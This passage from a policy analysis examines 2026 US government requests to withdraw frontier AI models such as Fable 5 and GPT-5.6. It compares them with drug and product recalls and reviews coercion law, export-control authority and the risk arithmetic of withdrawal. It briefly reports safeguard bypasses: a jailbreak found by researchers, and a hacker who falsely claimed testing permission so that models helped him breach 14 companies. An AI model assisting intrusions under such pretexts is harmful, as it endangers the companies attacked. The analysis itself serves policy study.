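Of the possible explanations, the burden on the company best fits these answers. Google and Anthropic agreed to small requests even for models already in use, and Anthropic agreed to two of them without any public evidence that they were justified. Companies may care about evidence only when a request is burdensome. Meta is the exception because it accepted a long delay, but its regulator had an established power to order one. In June 2026, by contrast, nobody had ever used export controls to shut down a public AI model, and Anthropic's executives may have doubted that officials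 would do it.

Companies do not need to have seen a recent use of force to comply, since Meta, Google and Anthropic (over SK Telecom) all did so before the order of 12 June. The order may still have helped persuade OpenAI to agree over GPT-5.6. The closest comparison available is between that case and the Fable 5 dispute, which involved models that officials placed at roughly the same level, under the same administration and in the same month. But the cases differ in several ways. OpenAI had not launched its model, so it had no customers to disappoint, and it could expect the restriction to end within weeks. It had also just watched the government shut down a competitor's product, and it was on much better terms with the White House. Herrera and Nolan noted that Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, while Dario Amodei sat across the room. Any of these differences could explain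 why OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not.

These seven cases are a very small and unrepresentative sample. Both refusals came from one company, Anthropic, and became widely known after the government punished it. If a developer refuses and officials drop the matter, neither has much reason to tell anyone. Quiet compliance can also go unreported. The SK Telecom request became public only when people involved in a later dispute talked to reporters, and the request about British testing was leaked.

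Companies complied, at least in part, with five of the seven known requests, counting Anthropic's apparent compliance over British testing, but unreported requests could change that rate greatly. If officials made another 20 requests that nobody reported, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% (5 of 27), if companies refused them all, to 93% (25 of 27), if they agreed to them all. A proper count could start with the 28 messages to developers that the government is withholding, particularly if any of the replies show a developer objecting to officials' choice of partners.

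## How well do voluntary withdrawal requests work for drugs and consumer products?

American regulators have been asking companies to withdraw medicines and household goods for decades, and these requests far outnumber the few known ones for AI models. Companies usually agree. Of those that refused, some changed their minds within days, while others kept selling for years during the regulator's formal process.

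### How a recall works

Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, recalls are voluntary, and a company may start one on its own or at the agency's request. The FDA reserves its requests for urgent situations. If a company refuses one, the next step is seizure or other court action, according to FindLaw's *Recall policy*. The FDA's definition of a recall, reproduced in the legislation database Lexaris, covers only products that the agency believes violate the law and would take legal action against. A company that recalls a product voluntarily therefore knows that the government could try to force the recall.

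When the FDA requests a recall, it must tell the company what the violation is, how serious the hazard is and how the recall should work, according to FindLaw's *Food and Drug Administration-requested recall*. FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* explains that the agency ranks hazards in three classes. In class I, the drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm. In class II, the harm is temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote, and in class III the drug is unlikely to hurt anyone. Class I recalls generally extend to individual patients, while class III recalls generally stop at wholesalers.

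The FDA has practical reasons to request a recall before taking formal action. An archived FDA manual described recalls as generally quicker and more efficient, especially for a widely distributed product. The agency also can't order recalls of most medicines, though it can for medical devices and biologic products such as vaccines, as the advocacy group Public Citizen noted in a statement quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Congress made an exception for controlled substances during the opioid crisis, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. For other medicines, the FDA has to go to court or withdraw its approval of the drug.

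Many recalls concern a faulty batch or a wrong label. Officials less often ask a company to stop selling an entire product that it has been selling legally, and agreeing costs the company much more. Such a request is also the closest equivalent to asking a developer to withdraw an AI model.

### The same threat, different answers

On 8 June 2017 the FDA asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to stop selling Opana ER, a long-acting opioid painkiller. After Endo reformulated the pills, people who abused them had shifted from snorting to injecting, which can spread HIV and hepatitis C. The FDA had never before tried to remove an opioid from sale because of abuse (FDA, 2017).

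The FDA had made its case publicly before the request. In March its outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, UPI (2017) reported. The FDA also said it would begin withdrawing the drug's approval if Endo refused, according to Pharmacy Times. Endo's shares fell by as much as 13% on the news, Reuters reported. The company agreed four weeks after the request and told investors to expect a charge against its profits, Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*.

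The maker of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, faced the same threat and fought it. The FDA had approved the drug in 2011 on early evidence, on condition that the company run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The trial did not confirm it. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA commissioner and chief scientist then reviewed the record and ruled against the company. Their decision came in April 2023, two and a half years after the first proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*), and the company could lawfully sell Makena until then.

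Amgen is now using the same procedure to defend Tavneos, a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. The FDA asked Amgen to withdraw it on 16 January 2026, and Amgen declined on 28 January, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen resists FDA request to pull rare disease drug Tavneos*. MedPage Today's *FDA vs. Amgen* (2026) reported that the FDA was concerned that the drug's original developer had re-judged the main results for 9 of the 331 patients in the trial. By late April the FDA's drug centre had proposed to withdraw approval. It alleged that someone had "manipulated" the data and said it was increasingly worried about the drug's safety, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA turns up heat on Amgen, proposing to rescind approval of Tavneos*. Amgen (2026) filed its formal response on 23 July, asking for a ruling in its favour or a hearing. Tavneos was still on sale more than six months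 after the FDA's request.

A slow procedure makes refusal valuable. Suppose that a drug earns a profit of π a year, that the formal process takes T years, and that resisting costs the company L in legal fees, damages and lost goodwill. Even a company that is certain to lose in the end does better by refusing if

πT > L

If a drug made a hypothetical $100 million a year in profit and refusing to withdraw it kept it on sale for two and a half years, as happened with Makena, the company would come out ahead unless refusing cost it more than $250 million. A company that might win the dispute has even more reason to refuse, because winning would also protect its later profits.

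This arithmetic shows why the threat of an order may do little to persuade a company if the order is years away. It does not prove that money was the motive, and Amgen argues that its analyses support the drug and that patients have very few alternatives. Endo could also have demanded a hearing, but it probably expected resistance to be unusually expensive, since it would have been defending an opioid during the opioid epidemic, after independent experts had voted against it.

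### Refusals that lasted only days

Sarepta Therapeutics refused an FDA request on a Friday and gave in the following Monday. The request concerned Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys. Two teenage patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure, and in June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to patients who couldn't walk. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body.

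On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta (2025) told patients' families that it had learned of the coming request from the media and had declined it because there was no new safety information about patients who could walk. It also pointed out that the therapy in the third case used a different dose and manufacturing process.

Sarepta was in a weak position, however. On the same day, the FDA suspended trials of several of its experimental therapies and revoked a designation for technologies that can be reused in more than one drug. Sarepta's shares fell more than 35%, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025). Elevidys is a biologic, so the FDA may also have been able to order a recall, though neither the FDA's announcement nor Sarepta's statements mentioned that power.

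On 21 July Sarepta announced that it would stop shipping the drug at the end of the next day. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said that "maintaining that productive working relationship required this temporary suspension". The company did not say that its view of the evidence had changed. It stopped selling the drug largely to protect its relationship with the FDA, whose decisions it needed on its trials and the drug's label.

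On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments to patients who could walk, after concluding that Elevidys had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. The FDA's request had therefore paused shipments to those patients for about six days. In November the FDA (2025) added its most prominent type of warning to the label, limited the drug to patients who can walk, and required a study of 200 patients. The lasting restriction applied to patients who cannot walk, whom Sarepta had stopped supplying in June, before the FDA asked for a complete halt.

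Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, held out a little longer when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) urged it to recall its Tread+ treadmill, which had pulled children underneath. The CPSC knew of at least 39 incidents, including one death, according to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*. The CPSC generally has to hold a hearing before it can order a recall, but it can warn the public much sooner. On 17 April 2021, it told households with small children or pets to stop using the machine.

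According to Fortune (2021), Peloton replied that the treadmill met the applicable safety standards and that owners should keep children away from it. The warning was not a recall, so owners who followed its advice could not get a refund. Consumer Reports removed the treadmill from its ratings four days later. On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton stopped sales and offered full refunds in what the CPSC announced as a voluntary recall.

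Peloton later agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000. The CPSC had accused it of failing to report the hazard immediately and of distributing 38 of the recalled treadmills after the recall. The duty to report matters for requests because, although a company may be free to dispute whether its product is dangerous enough to recall, it risks a penalty if it doesn't report accidents in the meantime. The June 2026 order on AI review places no such duty on developers.

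### How often companies comply, and how much comes back

WBUR reported that companies "almost always comply" with the FDA's informal requests to withdraw a drug, but gave no count. There may be few cases, since *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market* (Brennan, 2017) described requests to remove a drug over safety or effectiveness as "a relative rarity".

| Product | What the regulator did first | Company's first answer | Result | Time taken |
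|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opana ER | Requested removal, June 2017 | Agreed | Endo withdrew the drug | 4 weeks to agreement |
| Makena | Proposed to withdraw approval, 2020 | Asked for a hearing | FDA withdrew approval | 2½ years |
| Tread+ | Urged a recall, then warned the public, April 2021 | Resisted | Recall with refunds | 18 days from the warning |
| Elevidys | Requested a halt, July 2025 | Refused | Pause, then a narrower approval | 4 days to the pause |
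| Tavneos | Requested withdrawal, January 2026 | Refused | Amgen sought a hearing | Over 6 months, undecided in July 2026 |

Only one of these five companies agreed when first asked. But refusals attract far more attention than quiet agreement, so the true compliance rate is almost certainly higher than one in five.

After a company agrees to a recall, it still has to carry it out. To measure progress, the FDA asks companies to report how many customers they have notified, how many replied, and how many products each one returned or corrected, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. The simplest measure of completion is the number of units returned or corrected divided by the number sold. Some owners may not receive the notice or act on it. If a notice reached 80% of a treadmill's owners and half of those acted on it, the recall would deal with only 40% of the machines. A low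 figure is hard to interpret, since an owner who did not reply may have thrown the product away or still be using it every day.

For some products, withdrawal can only prevent further use. When the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, it acknowledged that some of the drug had already been distributed, and told patients with questions to speak to their healthcare providers. Doctors give Elevidys as a single dose, and almost 1,000 patients had already received it when Sarepta paused shipments.

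### How far the comparison holds for AI

A hosted AI model is much easier to withdraw than a Peloton treadmill. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, without customers having to return anything, and could restore it without replacing any stock. This makes a short precautionary pause more practical for AI than for most products, although customers lose the service suddenly. Developers of open-weight models cannot shut off downloaded copies, and they are worse placed than Peloton because they may have no list of owners to notify.

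The Commerce Department's order also took effect far faster than a withdrawal of drug approval. In the formula above, T was close to zero, so Anthropic had almost nothing to gain by waiting for the order. It still declined to withdraw Fable 5. One likely reason is that a threat has to be believable as well as quick to carry out. Drug companies know that the FDA can withdraw an approval and roughly how it would do so, but the threat against Anthropic had no precedent.

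Evidence is a harder problem. The FDA approves a drug after judging its benefits against its risks, and can later ask whether that judgement still holds. AI developers need no such approval, so officials have no earlier finding to revisit. The treadmill is a closer match, since Peloton did not need the CPSC's approval to sell it, but the commission could point to 39 incidents and a child's death. With Fable 5, officials had a demonstration of what a user might do, and neither side reported that anyone had been harmed. Officials could not sensibly have waited until people were harmed, because a single successful attack on a hospital or a bank might be very serious. They therefore had to rely on test results, although there was no agreed pass mark.

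The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could eventually serve some of the same purpose as the FDA's three recall classes, by letting an official state how serious a problem is in terms the company already accepts. Its weakness is that the companies most likely to receive withdrawal requests are helping to write it. The FDA's advisers on Opana ER were independent experts, which made their vote harder for Endo to dismiss.

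Published evidence does not always persuade a company to withdraw a product, as Makena's failed trial showed, but it can still influence the people who use the product. The CPSC's warning gave parents a reason to stop using the treadmill before Peloton agreed to a recall. Hospitals and banks could likewise stop using an AI model, but only if officials told them what was wrong with it, which the Commerce Department did not do in June.

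AI developers also lack a settled way to appeal. Amgen knows which office has accused it, has filed its answer in a numbered public docket, and can ask for a hearing, whereas Anthropic had a series of phone calls and then a letter. A full hearing before withdrawal would be a poor model for AI, because a process as long as Makena's would take longer than most frontier models stay in use. Sarepta's case is a better fit for a product that a company can switch off and on. Within a week, Sarepta stopped shipments, the FDA reviewed the data, and the drug returned for most patients. But Sarepta agreed to stop first because it depended on the FDA for nearly everything it hoped to sell, and no American agency has similar standing authority over AI developers.

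## When does a request become coercion, and what legal powers stand behind it?

American officials may ask a company to do almost anything, including withdraw a product they have no power to ban. But the First Amendment forbids them from using threats to suppress speech. Three Supreme Court cases, none of them about AI, are the main guide to when a request becomes such a threat.

### The coercion cases

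In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution for obscenity. A police officer then visited one large distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and the distributor returned his unsold copies. The publishers sued and won. The Court held that the commission was running a system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore veiled threats of prosecution. It also objected that publishers got no notice or hearing. But it left officials free to consult a company informally if they genuinely want to help it obey a valid law.

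*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated New York's banks and insurers. The NRA alleged that she had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. To win, a plaintiff must show that a reasonable person could understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive. Officials may still criticise a company as harshly as they like. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages, so even a plaintiff with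 a good claim may collect nothing from the official.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction, largely because they could not show that the officials had caused the removals. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before the pressure started. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

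### Was the June request a threat?

Both sides can find support in the reported facts of 12 June, when officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

| What judges consider | Evidence of a threat | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | "Fix or withdraw", reportedly within 90 minutes | By officials' account, hours of pleading |
| Power over the company | The Commerce Department runs export controls | Nobody had used them this way before |
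| The company's reaction | Amodei knew that controls were coming | He kept arguing and left the model running |
| Mention of consequences | Lutnick said a letter was on its way | By officials' account, the letter was a last resort |

After Lutnick told Amodei that export controls were coming, the conversation was hard to call mere persuasion. The government's best defence is that the threat had nothing to do with speech. Regulators routinely threaten companies with enforcement, and the FDA's threat against Endo's opioid painkiller raised no First Amendment problem because pills are not speech.

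Anthropic could reply that *Bantam Books* protects informal talks about obeying a valid law, and that no known rule required a licence for Fable 5 until Lutnick's letter imposed one. Officials were threatening to create a new rule if the company refused, rather than helping it comply with an existing one. This is a good point about fairness, but it does not by itself make this a speech case.

The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. No public report describes a threat, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and judges are supposed to consider context. OpenAI did not sue. A customer who wanted earlier access would probably have struggled to show that the government caused the delay, as *Murthy* requires, because OpenAI said it also had its own reasons for releasing the model in phases. Anthropic would not have had that problem with Fable 5, because it kept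 the model running until the order arrived.

### Is releasing a model speech?

If a model is speech, requiring its developer to get permission before releasing it is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. If it is only a product, officials need little more than ordinary legal authority to impose that requirement.

Courts have treated published computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules on encryption software, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges applied a less demanding standard because the order was aimed at what the program did.

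These cases would help the developer of an open-weight model more than they help Anthropic, whose customers never see Fable 5's code or weights. Anthropic would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, either because the company shapes them through training or because users have a right to receive them. That question is open. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

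Even if a higher court decided that it is, officials could cite *Corley* and argue that they were regulating what exploit code does. They would then have to show that they had not restricted much more speech than necessary, which would be difficult if they had switched off a general-purpose model because of one way to make it repair code. The government could answer that it had barred only foreign nationals, and that Anthropic shut out everyone else because it could not tell which users were foreign. Lutnick's reported remark that taking the models offline was the goal would weaken that answer considerably.

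A developer can also claim that officials punished it for its public statements, whether or not the model itself is speech. Anthropic won on this ground when it challenged the Pentagon's supply chain label. Judge Rita Lin found unlawful retaliation in her ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms involves no speech. She relied heavily on officials' own statements, such as the complaint by Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, that Anthropic had "delivered a master class in arrogance".

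Without the officials' remarks, the free-speech claim would have been weaker. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that punishing a company for refusing to participate is not automatically punishment for speech, though it described the officials' words as close to an admission. The public record of the June decision contains nothing so explicit, so Anthropic would have had better arguments about the limits of export law than about free speech.

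### How export controls can switch off a model for everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department normally does this by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, and they often precede broader public restrictions.

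Under the deemed export rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco who is on a work visa counts as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

Anthropic had to shut out everyone because Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as users abroad. Checking each customer's passport would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many businesses build models into their own software, so a foreign employee's question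 can reach the model through an American employer's account.

### Why the legal ground was shaky

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers not designed for public AI systems whose users only exchange messages with a model over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the argument in detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Under the Commerce Department's 2016 rule, seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and potential access is not one. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design.

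The military-intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited was also a poor match for the order. The regulation covers users from a short list of countries, but the order applied to every foreign national, and the letter did not say what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The House had apparently seen a gap in the law too, since in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

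The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could also have used an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This is less convincing because it conflicts with the main argument. If customers never receive the model, Anthropic can hardly say it has already distributed it to the public.

The strongest reply is that the model's answers are the export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such software may therefore be controlled technology, and the user has received it. If the safeguards cannot reliably block those answers, officials can argue that only a ban on all foreign access will prevent illegal exports. Rozenshtein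 had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its Pentagon case, so his view that the June order had a plausible legal basis deserves some weight.

Officials could add that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of this. There is also a case for acting before the technical facts are settled. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless described a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities.

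The Harvard essay answers the first two points. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build. On distillation, the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The possibility of such laborious copying has not been enough to make something a release.

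The order therefore seems defensible for foreign employees who handle the weights, but doubtful for ordinary foreign users. If a court had upheld only the part covering those employees, the general shutdown would have ended, because only the ban on ordinary foreign users had forced Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone.

Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. No court had ruled on the argument by then. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning,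 without evidence, and without process".

A developer that sues would face further obstacles. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies. The developer could still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency had no power to act at all, but judges are reluctant to suspend national security decisions while a case proceeds. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted in June that the Pentagon's designation was still in force three months after commentators had predicted its quick defeat. A legally weak order can therefore still put strong pressure on a company, because even one that is fairly sure of winning eventually may lose the weeks in which its newest model is worth most.

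### Other powers over developers

Ball and Frazier considered the Defense Production Act the most likely of the laws that might let the president compel vetting, but still thought it a poor candidate. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts, and Title III lets him subsidise the production of critical materials. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, mainly to find weak points in supply chains. None of these clearly covers an order to hand over a model for testing.

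The act is even less suited to forcing a withdrawal, since Congress wrote it to make companies supply more. At a meeting in February, Hegseth threatened to use it for roughly that purpose, to make Anthropic provide its models without restrictions. He also threatened to label the company a security risk. Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because the first treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the second treats it as a danger to it.

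Ball and Frazier quickly dismissed two other laws, the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Many US sanctions rest on IEEPA. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", a term that might well cover a model's answers.

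Ball and Frazier concluded that the president could not impose vetting but could organise it with developers' consent. Under their plan, CAISI would test a model shortly before release. If the tests showed a danger to critical systems, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could declare that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. The declaration would make an existing fund available to help state and local governments and private organisations find and repair weaknesses. The plan requires no new power over developers because the government would help possible victims protect themselves and would not need to restrain the model.

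The legal analysis holds up well, but it did not consider the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce used five weeks later. If officials can require a licence to distribute a model, they can ask for testing in return for granting one. As the June controls were being lifted, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models. The promise was formally voluntary, but Anthropic had already lost more than two weeks of sales.

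#### Government purchasing

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes. But she held that Hegseth exceeded his powers when he also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

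Four weeks after Lin's ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite result. The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only that court can hear challenges to that designation. The law defines a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will sabotage or "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this covers only hostile acts. Two of the three judges held that motive is irrelevant and that to manipulate can mean to control skilfully, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would count as a risk whenever the Pentagon considered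 those limits unreasonable.

If this reading survives, the Pentagon will have strong leverage over every developer that sells to it, since all of them restrict how customers may use their models. A developer asked to delay a release might then worry about its contracts even if nobody mentions them. But the decision may be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

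### What informality costs, and what it buys

The Pentagon case is good evidence of the value of written reasons. In its only justification, a four-page memo, the Pentagon warned mainly that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during military operations. But the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim in court. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had shared their concerns beforehand. In June officials again judged a technical question quickly, and Anthropic had only a spoken explanation to answer. If officials misunderstood the jailbreak, the company had little chance to find out how.

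Lin held that before officials label an American company a security risk, they must normally notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. They may skip these steps in a real emergency. A serious jailbreak in a model with hundreds of millions of users might qualify as one, so the lack of warning in June is easier to excuse than the letter's failure to give reasons.

A company that receives only a request has nothing to challenge in court, because courts generally review final decisions that have legal consequences. Lin was willing to treat a social media post by Hegseth as such a decision because it claimed to bind every military contractor. A phone call asking for a favour binds nobody, even if the company gives in. Outsiders affected by the company's choice face the standing problem from *Murthy*.

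Informality also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that officials left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, although the same technique worked on it. Within two weeks, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so they were not simply sparing Anthropic's rival. But no published standard explains why OpenAI got a negotiated preview while Anthropic got an order. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the episode had "a flavor of picking winners and losers".

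In return, officials can act quickly. They agreed terms with OpenAI in a few days, whereas a public rule usually takes months, by which time the model may be out of date. They can also make narrower requests than any statute provides for, such as removing one partner or starting with 20 customers. They can discuss a weakness without publishing it, and they can quietly drop a bad request, as they did over British testing.

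Most of these advantages would remain if officials followed a little more procedure. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, which gave officials ample time to send the company a page stating what worried the reviewers and what would satisfy them. They could also have named someone outside the negotiation to hear an objection. In an emergency, officials could ask for a pause first and send the page a day or two later, with any classified details removed.

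## Does taking a model offline reduce the risk?

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within five hours of the Commerce Department's order, so officials got the shutdown they had wanted. Whether attackers lost more than defenders did is a separate question, which a simple formula can help to answer:

harm avoided = (extra harm per day × days offline) − loss to defenders

The extra harm per day is the damage attackers would do with the model minus the damage they would do with the next best one they can get. The loss to defenders is the damage they fail to prevent because they also have to use something worse.

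Suppose that a model goes offline for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 did. All the dollar figures below are invented.

| | Large capability gap | Small capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm per day over the next best model | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Harm prevented in 18 days | $180 million | $9 million |
| Loss to defenders | $50 million | $20 million |
| Harm avoided | $130 million | −$11 million |

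When the gap between the withdrawn model and the next best one is small, the withdrawal does more harm than good, even if the company complies fully. Defenders lose less than they would with a large gap, because they too can switch to the next best model. Keeping the model offline longer would not help, because defenders' losses also grow with time. Whether the gap is large or small, the benefit stops growing once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

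### What attackers could gain from Fable 5

Anthropic's position implies that there was almost no gap between Fable 5 and other available models in finding these flaws. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so attackers could already run it on their own computers.

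Anthropic was judging its own product, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed the research and agreed. He found "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", according to TechSpot. Stamos was not neutral, since he organised the open letter against the controls. Still, officials have not published any test results that contradict his finding.

The officials were worried about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. On this view, Amazon had shown that the safeguards could fail, and the danger depended on what the underlying model could do without them.

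The best independent evidence comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared several models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitBench scores count partial progress towards a working attack.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
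| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, while GPT-5.5's lead on the other test was small enough that it could be due to chance. Officials therefore had good reason to think that Mythos models could do something other models could not. But CAISI ran these tests with the American developers' external filters switched off, and it tested Mythos Preview, which predates the model behind Fable 5. The scores indicate roughly what an attacker would gain by completely defeating Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody has publicly shown that this is possible.

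Anthropic measured what one bypass gave its user, while officials feared that a better bypass might give more. The formula can account for both by multiplying the extra harm by the chance that attackers can reach the full model. In the large-gap example, withdrawing the model would prevent $180 million of harm if attackers were certain to be able to reach it, and would cost defenders $50 million. Withdrawal therefore breaks even when the chance is 50/180, or about 28%. One narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that the chance is that high, though a more dangerous model would justify withdrawal at a lower chance.

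A direct test could narrow the disagreement. One group of testers could use Fable 5 with the bypass, and another could use GPT-5.5, to attack software containing flaws that only Mythos is known to have found. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a comparison.

On 22 June, ten days into the shutdown, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a rival model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The update makes it harder to explain why officials were still keeping Mythos 5 from security companies and researchers. It does not prove that attackers had a substitute, because reproducing a known flaw is easier than building a complete attack, and OpenAI presented the update as part of its work with those companies and researchers.

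How much withdrawing a model reduces the risk depends on who is attacking. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025. He gave the models vague instructions and told them he had permission to test the systems. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren argued that the same hacker could now use a free model on his own computer. Withdrawing the newest model would barely affect someone like him, but it might slow a skilled team attacking a well-defended target.

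### How long the gap lasts

Developers of open-weight models eventually close even a large gap. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The 18-day shutdown lasted about a tenth as long as that lag.

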